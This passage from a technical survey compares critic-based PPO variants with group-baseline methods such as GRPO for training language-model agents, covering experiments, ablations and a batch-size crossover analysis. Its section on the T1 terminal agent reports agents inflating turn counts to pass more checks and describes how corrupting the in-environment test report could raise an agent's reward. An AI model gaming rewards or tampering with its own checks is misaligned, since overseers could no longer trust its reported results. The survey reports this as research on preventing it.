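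Skipping these positions also preserves the influence of later turns. With $\lambda=0.999$, a log file of 2,000 tokens would otherwise reduce the weight of everything after it to about 14%. At $\lambda=1$, skipping doesn't change the advantages because the intermediate predictions cancel. It does change them in SAO, which uses a length-adaptive $\lambda$ that is always below 1.

This rule leaves the environment's randomness in the residual, as Bai and colleagues point out in their analysis of it. The prediction at the start of the next turn takes the tool's output into account, so the shopping agent's residual would still be 0.4 or −0.4. Hou and colleagues therefore overstate the rule's effect when they say that it filters out this randomness.

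### SAO compared with GRPO

In their main experiments, Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve mathematics problems with Python, using 128 rollouts per batch for every method. They also applied their masking rule to GRPO to separate the effect of masking from the effect of the critic and single rollouts.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT November 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
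| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| GRPO with SAO's masking | 93.5% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 70.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 74.0% |

Masking accounts for most of the improvement. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, while GRPO with masking could keep training. The table gives ordinary GRPO's last scores before the collapse. SAO and GRPO with masking scored about the same for the first 400 steps, and then SAO pulled ahead by about 4 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the starting model solved 23.0%, GRPO with masking 27.0%, and SAO 29.8%, which is 14 more issues than GRPO with masking.

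Removing parts of SAO gave these results:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| All critic layers trained | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| VAPO, without SAO's masking | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Average of the prompt's last eight rewards, no critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |

The critic clearly did better than an average of past rewards. The evidence for the smaller design choices is less consistent, since freezing the attention layers added almost 7 points on one benchmark and almost nothing on the other. VAPO's AIME score is puzzling because it is higher than the 89.8% that SAO had reached after 400 steps, even though VAPO's training collapsed after about 90.

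### A reward that changes during training

When an agent serves real users, it may get only one response and one user reaction per prompt, and users' preferences can change. Hou and colleagues simulated these conditions with a writing task. The policy chose one of several styles, and a language model judged its response. The reward was 1 if the response was good and in the preferred style, and 0 otherwise. During training, the preferred style changed from cute to *chuunibyou* (a Japanese term for adolescent delusions of grandeur) and then to classical.

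SAO's policy switched styles soon after each change. When the baseline was instead the average of the last 128 rewards, the policy recovered more slowly and settled at a lower reward. The average still included high rewards from the previous phase, so at first it was a poor estimate of the rewards available after the change. A critic also has to relearn its predictions after a change, but it can adjust them separately for different prompts and partial responses.

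The test shows that single-rollout training can follow a changing reward in a simple setting, where the policy had to choose among three named styles and an automatic judge was always available. Real users give slower and less consistent feedback, and Hou and colleagues say that training on it would need stronger safeguards and a privacy review.

### SAO without a pretrained critic

SAO's pretrained critic is not public. In October 2026, Bai and colleagues tested what remains of the method without it. They started the critic as a copy of the policy with a new head, trained it alone for ten steps, and otherwise followed SAO closely. They call this version LiSAO. Their hybrid, Li²SAO, uses a group baseline until the critic is ready. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026:

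| Method | Single-turn, step 100 | Single-turn, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| LiSAO | 25.2% | 61.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Li²SAO | 42.5% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 64.6% |

GRPO finished slightly ahead of LiSAO on single-turn reasoning and slightly behind it on tool use. The three competitions have 90 problems in total, so a gap of 1.4 points is little more than one problem.

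The early gaps are much larger, and Bai's team attributes them to the untrained critic. When policy training began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on single-turn problems and −5 with Python, so the critic was adding noise. Explained variance reached zero after about 30 and 36 steps, respectively. This explains the slow start with Python well, but on single-turn problems LiSAO fell behind only after about 50 steps, when explained variance was already positive.

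For that case, Bai and colleagues suggest that a single solution contains little structure for a critic to use, whereas a tool-using rollout contains separate plans, calls and mistakes. But VAPO, which used a pretrained critic, beat a group baseline on single-turn mathematics, so LiSAO's critic may not have been good enough to distinguish promising steps from poor ones.

Li²SAO begins with eight rollouts per prompt. The policy trains on group-relative advantages, and the critic learns to predict the reward minus the group's average. If $p$ is the prompt's pass rate and $n$ the group size, the average target at state $s$ is

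$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\big(V(s)-p\big)$$

before the method discards groups with uniform rewards. Recognising a hard prompt no longer reduces the critic's loss, so it has to learn which responses to the same prompt are better. A second loss penalises the critic if it fails to score a successful response at least 0.1 above a failed one. Once the critic explains enough of the variation and ranks enough pairs correctly, training switches permanently to single rollouts. In these runs that happened after 142 and 137 steps, close to the limit of 150 at which the method would have switched regardless.

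On single-turn problems, Li²SAO already led GRPO by 7.4 points at step 100, which can't be due to the critic because it had not yet influenced the policy. One likely cause is ratio masking, which LiSAO and Li²SAO used and GRPO did not. This difference also weakens the comparison between GRPO and LiSAO, because masking alone greatly improved GRPO in SAO's experiments.

Bai's team also trained two 30-billion-parameter models as coding agents for 200 steps and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes the probability ratio over the whole response:

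| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.6% | 49.2% |
| GRPO | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| DAPO | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| GSPO | 25.8% | 53.6% |
| LiSAO | 25.4% | 53.2% |
| Li²SAO | 27.2% | 54.2% |

LiSAO beat GRPO on both models but lost to GSPO by two issues on each. A critic that starts untrained is therefore competitive on long coding tasks, but these results don't show that it is clearly better. Li²SAO's lead is larger, though only three issues on the coding model.

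### Token-level and turn-level critics

A critic for agents could predict one value per turn instead of one per token. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, trained such a critic for GPT-2 agents that played word games and shopped on a simulated website. With $a$ standing for everything the agent writes in one turn, the critic minimised

$$\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma V(s')\big)^2$$

where $s'$ is the state at the start of the next turn. Every token in the turn then received the advantage $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. In Twenty Questions, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score that took PPO more than 100,000. Much of this gain may come from reusing data, because ArCHer's critic learned from stored rollouts and PPO discarded them after each update. When Zhou's team kept only the latest 48 rollouts in another game, learning became unstable.

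ArCHer also gives a theoretical argument for predicting values by turn. In the worst case, the bound on a token-level critic's error is larger than a turn-level critic's by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. For $L=64$ and $\gamma=0.95$, this factor is 7.6. The argument assumes that the critic learns from its own later predictions, so errors accumulate from token to token. SAO's critic avoids this accumulation by learning from the observed reward.

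Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, compared the two kinds of critic directly. They argue that a token-level critic has to handle two very different transitions, since the state grows by one token within a turn and by a whole block of tool output between turns. Turn-PPO reads the critic's prediction just before the policy starts writing and gives the whole turn one advantage. The tasks were WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The figures are average rewards:

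| Task and policy | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO was better in every row, but the critic was not its only difference from token-level PPO. It clipped whole turns, so a turn whose probability had changed too much had no effect on the policy. It also made bootstrapping easier to tune. Li and colleagues found that $\lambda=0.9$ worked well over turns, but they had to keep $\lambda=1$ over tokens because lower values made training diverge. They did not test length-adaptive $\lambda$, which addresses that problem.

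SAO's ablation gave the opposite result. After 400 steps, the token-level critic scored 89.8% on AIME 2025 and 66.8% on BeyondAIME. A version that used the prediction at the last token of each turn scored 87.3% and 62.8%, and one that averaged the predictions over the turn scored 85.8% and 60.5%. Hou and colleagues conclude that long reasoning needs finer-grained credit assignment.

These turn-level versions took each turn's value from tokens inside the turn, a handicap that Turn-PPO avoids. Suppose the chance of success is 0.4 before a turn, rises to 0.7 once the policy has written a good command, and stays at 0.7 through the next turn. Turn-PPO's one-step advantage for the good turn is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With the last-token version it is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and the previous turn gets the 0.3. A baseline taken from the end of a turn also biases the gradient, because it depends on the tokens being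 evaluated.

Turn length may explain the rest of the disagreement. SAO's policy wrote long reasoning between tool calls, and a single advantage per turn can't separate the good reasoning in a turn from the bad. Turn-PPO's lead was also smallest with long reasoning, at 0.01. Its results make a turn-level critic a reasonable choice when turns are short. SAO's ablation doesn't show how well a correctly placed turn-level critic would do when turns are long.

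Token-level critics can also use rewards for individual turns. MT-PPO, a method in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025), adds a reward at the last token of each intermediate turn, and ordinary token-level GAE propagates it to earlier tokens. This requires a way to score single turns, which many agent tasks lack.

### T1: a reward for partial progress

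T1, which Yang and colleagues at Tencent published in September 2026, trains a 122-billion-parameter policy to do tasks in a computer terminal. The critic is equally large and alternates with the policy on the same GPUs, so each network has to fit on them by itself. The optimiser data for one network's expert layers totals about 1.4 terabytes, so the only way to reduce each GPU's share is to add more GPUs.

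A training step takes about an hour. To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts, the system starts 560 attempts, keeps the first 512 to finish, and cancels the rest. It can do this because it makes only one attempt at each task. If it compared a group of attempts at the same task, cancelling some of them would damage the group's baseline. However, the slowest attempts tend to be at the hardest tasks, so the policy gets less practice on those tasks.

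T1's reward is the number of checks that the finished task passes, divided by 20. Passing half the checks therefore earns 0.5 on a task with 20 checks but 0.1 on a task with four. Yang's team used the count rather than the proportion because harder tasks generally have more checks, and each check is meant to represent a similar amount of work. This also gives tasks with many checks more influence on training. The median task has four checks, so a complete solution to it normally earns 0.2.

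The team changed the reward after its preliminary runs, in which a better-calibrated critic had not raised the policy's reward. With the new reward, a failed attempt earns 0.15 if it passes three checks and 0.35 if it passes seven, and the policy can learn from the difference. Yang and colleagues recommend judging the critic by explained variance and the policy by its results on separate tasks.

Training started from a supervised model and a warmed-up critic, and it raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% (44 of 89 tasks) to 64.0% (57 tasks). The team tested a checkpoint every ten steps, and 64.0% is the best result, so it may be partly due to luck. Scores between steps 20 and 60 were 55% to 57%. However, the model also improved on two other benchmarks, from 28.3% to 38.0% on Terminal-Bench Hard and from an average reward of 23.6 to 27.9 on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench.

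It is unclear how much of this came from the new reward. An earlier run that rewarded only complete success reached 47.2%, but it also used different tasks, a weaker starting policy and an untrained critic. A short GRPO trial with the same reward and tasks as the main run scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, compared with 56.2% after 10 steps in the main run. Twenty steps are too few to show what GRPO would have scored with longer training.

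Rewarding agents for the number of checks they pass can also lead to reward hacking. In runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, agents took more and more turns to pass additional checks, and adding a length penalty did not stop the growth. In the main run, which had no length penalty, the average number of turns doubled from about 10 to 21 and then levelled off. Turn counts can also rise without reward hacking. In one run, the average rose from 22 turns to 30 because 98.3% of the agents' attempts to summarise their full history failed, so they forgot finished work and repeated it. A length penalty would not have fixed the failed summaries.

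The main defence was to remove tasks that an agent could exploit. A language model reviewed the tasks and rejected those with leaked tests, shortcuts, hidden requirements or checks too weak to confirm the goal. Dividing by a fixed 20, rather than by the highest count in the batch, also prevents one extreme attempt from changing the rewards of all the others.

One remaining weakness is that the checks run inside the environment that the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering. If the detailed report is missing, the reward falls back to 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. An agent that solved a task with four checks and damaged the report could therefore earn 1 instead of 0.2. Yang and colleagues do not report any agent doing this, and they propose read-only test files and checksums as the next step.

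## Experiments comparing critics with group baselines

VAPO, BPCO and SAO each beat a group baseline, while Ahmadian and colleagues found a critic no better than a running average of rewards. Most of these experiments changed other things besides the baseline, so they are weak evidence of the critic's own effect.

### What makes a comparison fair

Experiments comparing critics with group baselines should train the policy on the same objective in both cases. In SAO's experiments, for example, most of the gain over GRPO came from the masking rule rather than the critic.

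The runs being compared should also have equal budgets. Counting rollouts is reasonable when generation uses most of the compute, but unlike counting total compute, it leaves out the training of the critic. Counting policy updates works only if the batches are the same size. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a run with twice the batch size has learned from twice as many responses after the same number of updates.

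PPO also needs a tuned $\lambda$, since a poor setting can make a good critic look useless. The comparison should cover several batch sizes, because bootstrapping reduces noise but adds bias, while a larger batch reduces only noise. A critic may therefore help at one batch size and hurt at another. VAPO trained with batches of 512 and SAO with batches of 128, and neither result shows how a critic would perform with batches of 4,000.

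### DeepSeek's comparison

*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO with GRPO on MATH, using a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. PPO did much worse than GRPO at $\lambda=0.95$ and came close to it at $\lambda=1$. The paper concludes that GRPO is more practical, because PPO needs tuning and a second large network.

The experiment meets few of the conditions above. It used one model and one task, did not vary the batch size, and put the KL penalty in the reward for PPO but in the loss for GRPO. At $\lambda=1$ the critic serves only as a baseline, so the near-tie suggests that it was about as good a baseline as the group average. The experiment did not test moderate bootstrapping, although Yuan's team later beat GRPO with $\lambda=0.99$ and lost to it with $\lambda=1$.

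*DeepSeek-R1* also argues that long reasoning makes a critic's task less feasible, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written. Such revisions make the value of a partial response harder to learn, but the value is still meaningful because it is an average over everything the policy might do next, including its corrections.

### Control tasks

Simulated control tasks take little compute, so experiments on them can be repeated many times. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler baselines on five such tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. The study ran each method with ten seeds for a million steps. PPO clearly performed best on every task except pole balancing, the shortest. The methods without a critic all did about equally well, whether they subtracted a group average, a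 moving average or nothing.

This comparison kept the clipping and the number of steps equal, but other differences favoured PPO. PPO updated the policy after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations, while GRPO updated it only after whole episodes. In HalfCheetah, a running task with episodes of 1,000 steps, PPO therefore got about eight times as many rounds of updates. PPO also discounted later rewards, unlike GRPO. No method without a critic learned HalfCheetah when rewards were undiscounted, but GRPO made progress with a discount factor of 0.9.

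The groups also provided weaker baselines than those in language-model training because they mixed episodes with different starting states. The group average therefore partly reflected how favorable those states were, which may be why groups of 8 beat larger ones. The results show that a single score per episode is a poor training signal when rewards arrive at every step, but most language-model tasks give one reward at the end.

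*Group Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gave an early sign that batch size matters. It compared PPO at its standard settings with a method whose baseline is the average return of the parallel rollouts at the same time step, over 200 iterations. In HalfCheetah, PPO scored 1,346 and the group method 1,032 with four rollouts, but with 128 rollouts PPO scored 1,517 and the group method 2,774. In LunarLander, PPO led clearly with 4 and 16 rollouts and trailed with 32 and 128.

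### A comparison across batch sizes

The broadest test so far dates from November 2026, when Wei and colleagues reported more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied batch size, bootstrapping and task together:

| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B base | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens |
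| Rollouts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

PPO and GRPO used the same objective, which drops tokens whose probability ratio is outside the range 0.5 to 5. At each batch size, both methods trained on the same number of rollouts, but GRPO used groups of up to 16 rollouts per prompt and PPO used one rollout per prompt. The critic learned from observed rewards and was pretrained in the language-model tasks.

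PPO used VAPO's length-adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. The smaller the value, the more PPO bootstraps from the critic. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and two benchmarks of terminal tasks:

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
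| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% | 38.5% |

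In mathematics, the best PPO version led GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 rollouts per update and by 1.9 with 16. GRPO gained more from larger batches, and from 1,024 rollouts on it led the heavily bootstrapped PPO version and tied with the other two. For terminal agents, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 512 rollouts, and all three methods were within 0.6 points of one another at 2,048. The middle setting, $\alpha=0.5$, was the best PPO version or within 0.2 points of it in every comparison except terminal agents at 512 rollouts, so it looks like a sensible default.

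The small error bars on the terminal results understate the uncertainty. Each method had one training run per batch size, and the error bars reflect eight evaluations of the same model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. Each language-model setting also used only one starting model.

The critics received information hidden from the policy, namely reference answers and solutions in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in terminal tasks. In mathematics, a critic without this information explained much less of the variation in rewards at the last token (0.53 instead of 0.97), but this hardly affected the policy it trained, whose benchmark average was within 0.3 points. No such comparison was run for terminal agents, where the hidden tests may be much more informative to a critic.

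Another part of PPO's lead may come from seeing more tasks. With 128 rollouts per update and groups of 16, GRPO trained on 8 terminal tasks per update, or at most 1,600 of the 14,101 training tasks over the run. PPO trained on 128 tasks per update, enough to go through the full set almost twice. GRPO matched that coverage only at a batch size of 2,048, where it caught up with PPO. As with BPCO, the benefit of task variety is real but separate from that of more accurate credit assignment.

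### Longer and harder tasks

The control tasks let Wei's team change the length of an episode and nothing else. They called one method ahead if its lead was more than twice the standard error:

| Task and actions per episode | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
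| Pendulum, 200 | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still leads at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | PPO's lead ends at 256 | PPO still leads at 65,536 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |

With longer episodes, GRPO usually needed larger batches to catch up with PPO. At the same episode length, it did worse against PPO in HalfCheetah than in Pendulum, which has fewer inputs and actions. Lighter bootstrapping kept PPO competitive for longer. The language-model results fit this pattern, since the two methods tied at a larger batch size for terminal agents than for mathematics. But those two settings also differ in model, training data and reward, so the difference can't be attributed to episode length alone.

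In the control tasks, PPO without bootstrapping ($\lambda=1$) scored within 0.004 of PPO with light bootstrapping ($\alpha=1.5$) at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the lightly bootstrapped critic's benefit in these tasks must therefore have come from its use as a baseline.

### Gradient alignment and noise

Wei and colleagues explain the crossover through the direction of the gradient. Since common optimisers largely ignore the gradient's length, its direction matters most. Let $g$ be the true policy gradient and $\hat g$ the estimate from one rollout. Two numbers describe a method:

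$$c=\cos\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\,g\big),\qquad \nu=\frac{\text{Var}(\hat g)}{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2}$$

The alignment $c$ measures whether the method's estimates point in the right direction on average. It is 1 for a group average without division by the standard deviation. Bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic usually lowers it. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much individual estimates scatter around their average.

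Averaging $B$ rollouts leaves the mean gradient unchanged and divides the variance by $B$. The squared length of the batch gradient $\hat g_B$ is then on average $1+\nu/B$ times that of the mean gradient, which gives approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B,g)\big]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A small batch is limited by noise. As the batch grows, the cosine approaches $c$ and can't exceed it. Setting the cosines for PPO and GRPO equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes:

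$$B^*=\frac{k\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-k},\qquad k=\Big(\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}}\Big)^2$$

As an illustration, suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has 1 and 400. Then $k=0.64$ and $B^*=(0.64\times400-100)/(1-0.64)\approx433$ rollouts. If lighter bootstrapping raised PPO's alignment to 0.95 and its noise scale to 200, the crossover would move to about 1,650:

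| Rollouts per update | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

At 4,096 rollouts, the lightly bootstrapped version performs only slightly worse than GRPO, and the difference could easily go unnoticed in a training run. This is consistent with the many ties at large batch sizes.

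The account may also explain why long tasks favour a critic. When a bounded reward comes only at the end, the variance of the basic policy-gradient estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of actions, because each action adds its own random term. If both noise scales doubled, $B^*$ would double too. The noise may grow more slowly than this, and the proof of the upper bound doesn't cover group baselines or bootstrapping.

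Wei's team tested the account in the control tasks, where about two million rollouts gave them a nearly exact gradient. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. As the number of actions increased from 5 to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. Every PPO version in HalfCheetah had lower alignment than GRPO, but PPO's noise scale was also lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, PPO had both lower alignment and a higher noise scale, so according to the formula GRPO would do better at any batch size.

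The tests cover single updates in small networks. In language-model training, stale data and the optimiser's adjustments weaken the link between the cosine and progress. Nobody has yet measured the alignment and noise scale of the terminal agents.

### The cost of equal accuracy

Larger batches use more compute, so a tie at 2,048 rollouts doesn't make the two methods equally efficient. For terminal agents, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ scored 33.8% at a batch size of 128 and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed a batch size of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. Wei and colleagues left the critic's pretraining out of these figures because all the PPO runs shared it. Adding the full pretraining time of about 50 GPU-hours to this one run would raise PPO's total to 141, still less than half of GRPO's.

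At 2,048 rollouts the order reversed, and GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 rollouts had the highest average score and used less compute than any run with 4,096. The estimates leave out the CPUs that run the terminal tasks. CPU use grows with the number of rollouts, so counting it would favour small batches with a critic.

All runs of a given task stopped after the same number of updates. GRPO with 128 rollouts might have reached PPO's score with more updates, and even four times as many updates would have used no more rollouts in total than the run with 512. The figures of 91 and 342 GPU-hours therefore compare two fixed schedules, and the fewest GPU-hours GRPO would need to reach that score is unknown.

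### Learning rates and large batches

Wei's team also kept the policy's learning rate at $10^{-6}$ for every batch size. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found this rate suitable for 1,024 rollouts and got the best results at other sizes by scaling it with the square root of the batch size. Their rule would give about $6\times10^{-8}$ for a batch of 4 and $2\times10^{-6}$ for 4,096. A rate that is too high for a small batch probably hurts the noisier method more, which would exaggerate PPO's lead at small batch sizes. But a lower rate would also slow learning over a fixed number of updates, so its net effect is hard to predict.

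Li, Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO. When they scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, the model learned about equally well per response at every batch size from 512 to 8,192. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the same score and took 42% longer.

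Large batches can also take less time per response, because a GPU generates many responses at once more efficiently than a few. On the same hardware, GRPO reached the target in 8.4 hours with 8,192 responses per update, compared with 11.9 hours with 1,024. With 16,384, it needed 60% more responses and took 14.7 hours. A developer who can use batches of several thousand responses is in the range where Wei's results favour dropping the critic.

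For PPO, on a different model, learning per response stayed about the same from 256 to 2,048 responses and changed at 4,096. The policy's gradients shrank as batches grew, as expected when averaging reduces noise, but the critic's barely shrank. Li and colleagues suggest that the critic may work best with a different batch size from the policy. If so, experiments that use the same batch size for both, as most do, may underestimate the critic.

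### One rollout per prompt or many

A critic leaves the developer free to choose how many rollouts each prompt gets. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show what that freedom is worth in a single update. With $B$ rollouts in total, $m$ of them for each prompt, and a fixed baseline, the variance of the gradient is

$$\frac{\Sigma_w}{B}+\frac{m\,\Sigma_b}{B}$$

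where $\Sigma_w$ is the variance among responses to one prompt and $\Sigma_b$ the variance between prompts. If $\Sigma_w$ is 10 and $\Sigma_b$ is 1, going from one rollout per prompt to eight raises the variance by 64%. Tests on a 7-billion-parameter model confirmed the direction, with a larger gap when the prompts came from several domains. A critic may therefore be worth more in mixed training than in Wei's mathematics runs. In the Turn-PPO experiments, Li and colleagues likewise found that PPO did better with more varied prompts in each batch, while GRPO gained from more rollouts per prompt.

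Over a whole run, however, many rollouts per prompt can be better. Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test this, mostly with GRPO. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the total compute budget, levelling off at around 512 on easier problems and at a lower number on hard ones. They saw the same trend with PPO. They attribute it to interference between problems, which larger groups reduce by spreading the gains more evenly.

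The two findings are compatible because Choi's formula describes one update, while Cheng and colleagues made many passes over a fixed set of a few thousand problems. They advise putting more problems in each batch when repeated passes aren't possible. A developer with a fixed problem set and a large budget may want big groups anyway, and then the group baseline requires no extra rollouts.

With a group of eight responses, a better estimate of a prompt's difficulty also helps little. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares gradient errors on 500 questions for models with 0.5 billion parameters. With eight responses per question, the group baseline's error was close to that of an oracle baseline, and with 32 or 64 the two were almost the same. To beat a group of eight, a critic has to distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response, or reduce the number of rollouts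 needed per prompt so that more can be used on other prompts.

Allocating rollouts better could also strengthen the group baseline. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) reports that when every prompt gets the same number of rollouts, most of a batch can go to prompts whose responses all earn the same reward. Its method adapts the number of rollouts and keeps nearly the whole batch useful. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts each prompt's pass rate and divides a fixed budget to minimise gradient variance. Enlarging every group helps less, since *SALT* (2026) found that the number of independent learning signals levels off as groups grow. Wei's terminal runs used groups of equal size and excluded those with identical rewards from the loss, so GRPO with better allocation might catch up with PPO at a smaller batch size.

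POISE, a method from Choi's team, allows training on varied prompts without a second large network. It uses a linear model to predict each prompt's pass rate from the policy's hidden states and uncertainty. Each prompt gets two rollouts, and the baseline for each comes from the other's hidden states, which keeps the gradient unbiased. At equal compute, POISE beat DAPO on a mixture of six domains. Its baseline is one number per response, so it can replace a critic that mainly estimates prompt difficulty but not one that assigns credit to single steps.

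## Comparison with rejection sampling, preference optimisation and other reward-based methods

A developer who has a source of reward can improve a model's responses without PPO or another policy-gradient algorithm. Some methods only choose among finished responses. Others imitate the best responses or fit the policy to stored comparisons. These methods are simpler than PPO, but most lack at least one of its features: training on fresh responses from the current policy, learning from failures, or assigning separate credit to each token.

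### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes $n$ responses to a user's prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Every request therefore requires generating $n$ responses, and the method can only select from what the model already writes. If 20% of the model's responses are good, 16 attempts include at least one good response 97% of the time, but if only 0.1% are good, they do so 1.6% of the time. A test suite or a proof checker can also choose the response, but a verifier that needs a reference answer can't, because nobody has the answer to a user's new question.

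If no two scores tie, best-of-n moves the distribution of responses away from the original model by a known amount:

$$\text{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.8 nats for $n=16$ and 10 nats for $n=60{,}000$.

Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n alongside PPO in their experiment with a gold reward model. With $d$ again the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n followed

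$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

which peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. They chose this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it still held when they raised $n$ to 60,000.

PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Best-of-n only reweights responses from the original model, while PPO moves the policy a little further with every update. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare over-optimisation between methods. When Gao's team compared the two at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the methods looked much more alike. PPO's gold reward lagged at first but reached a higher peak. Best-of-n is probably safer in practice mainly because few developers have the compute for a large $n$.

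In the same experiments, adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the score from the smaller reward model at any given KL divergence, but did not raise the gold reward. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

A better reward model seems to help best-of-n more than PPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on the same preference data. Best-of-n raised a supervised model's average benchmark score by 5.8 points with the smaller reward model and 10.3 with the larger. The larger model raised PPO's average only from 62.2 to 62.8, although it raised PPO's score on grade-school mathematics from 53% to 58%.

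### Rejection sampling and expert iteration

Training can build this selection into the weights, so that the model no longer needs to generate $n$ responses to each user prompt. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several responses to each training prompt, a verifier or reward model selects the good ones, and the model learns to imitate them through ordinary next-token training. Expert iteration repeats the cycle with the improved model.

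This is closer to a policy gradient than it looks. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the pass rate is $p$, and the responses come from the current policy. Imitating only the correct ones gives an average gradient, per sampled response, of

$$p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{correct}\big]=\nabla_\theta p$$

This is REINFORCE with a baseline of zero. Throwing away the wrong responses makes the gradient noisier but does not bias it.

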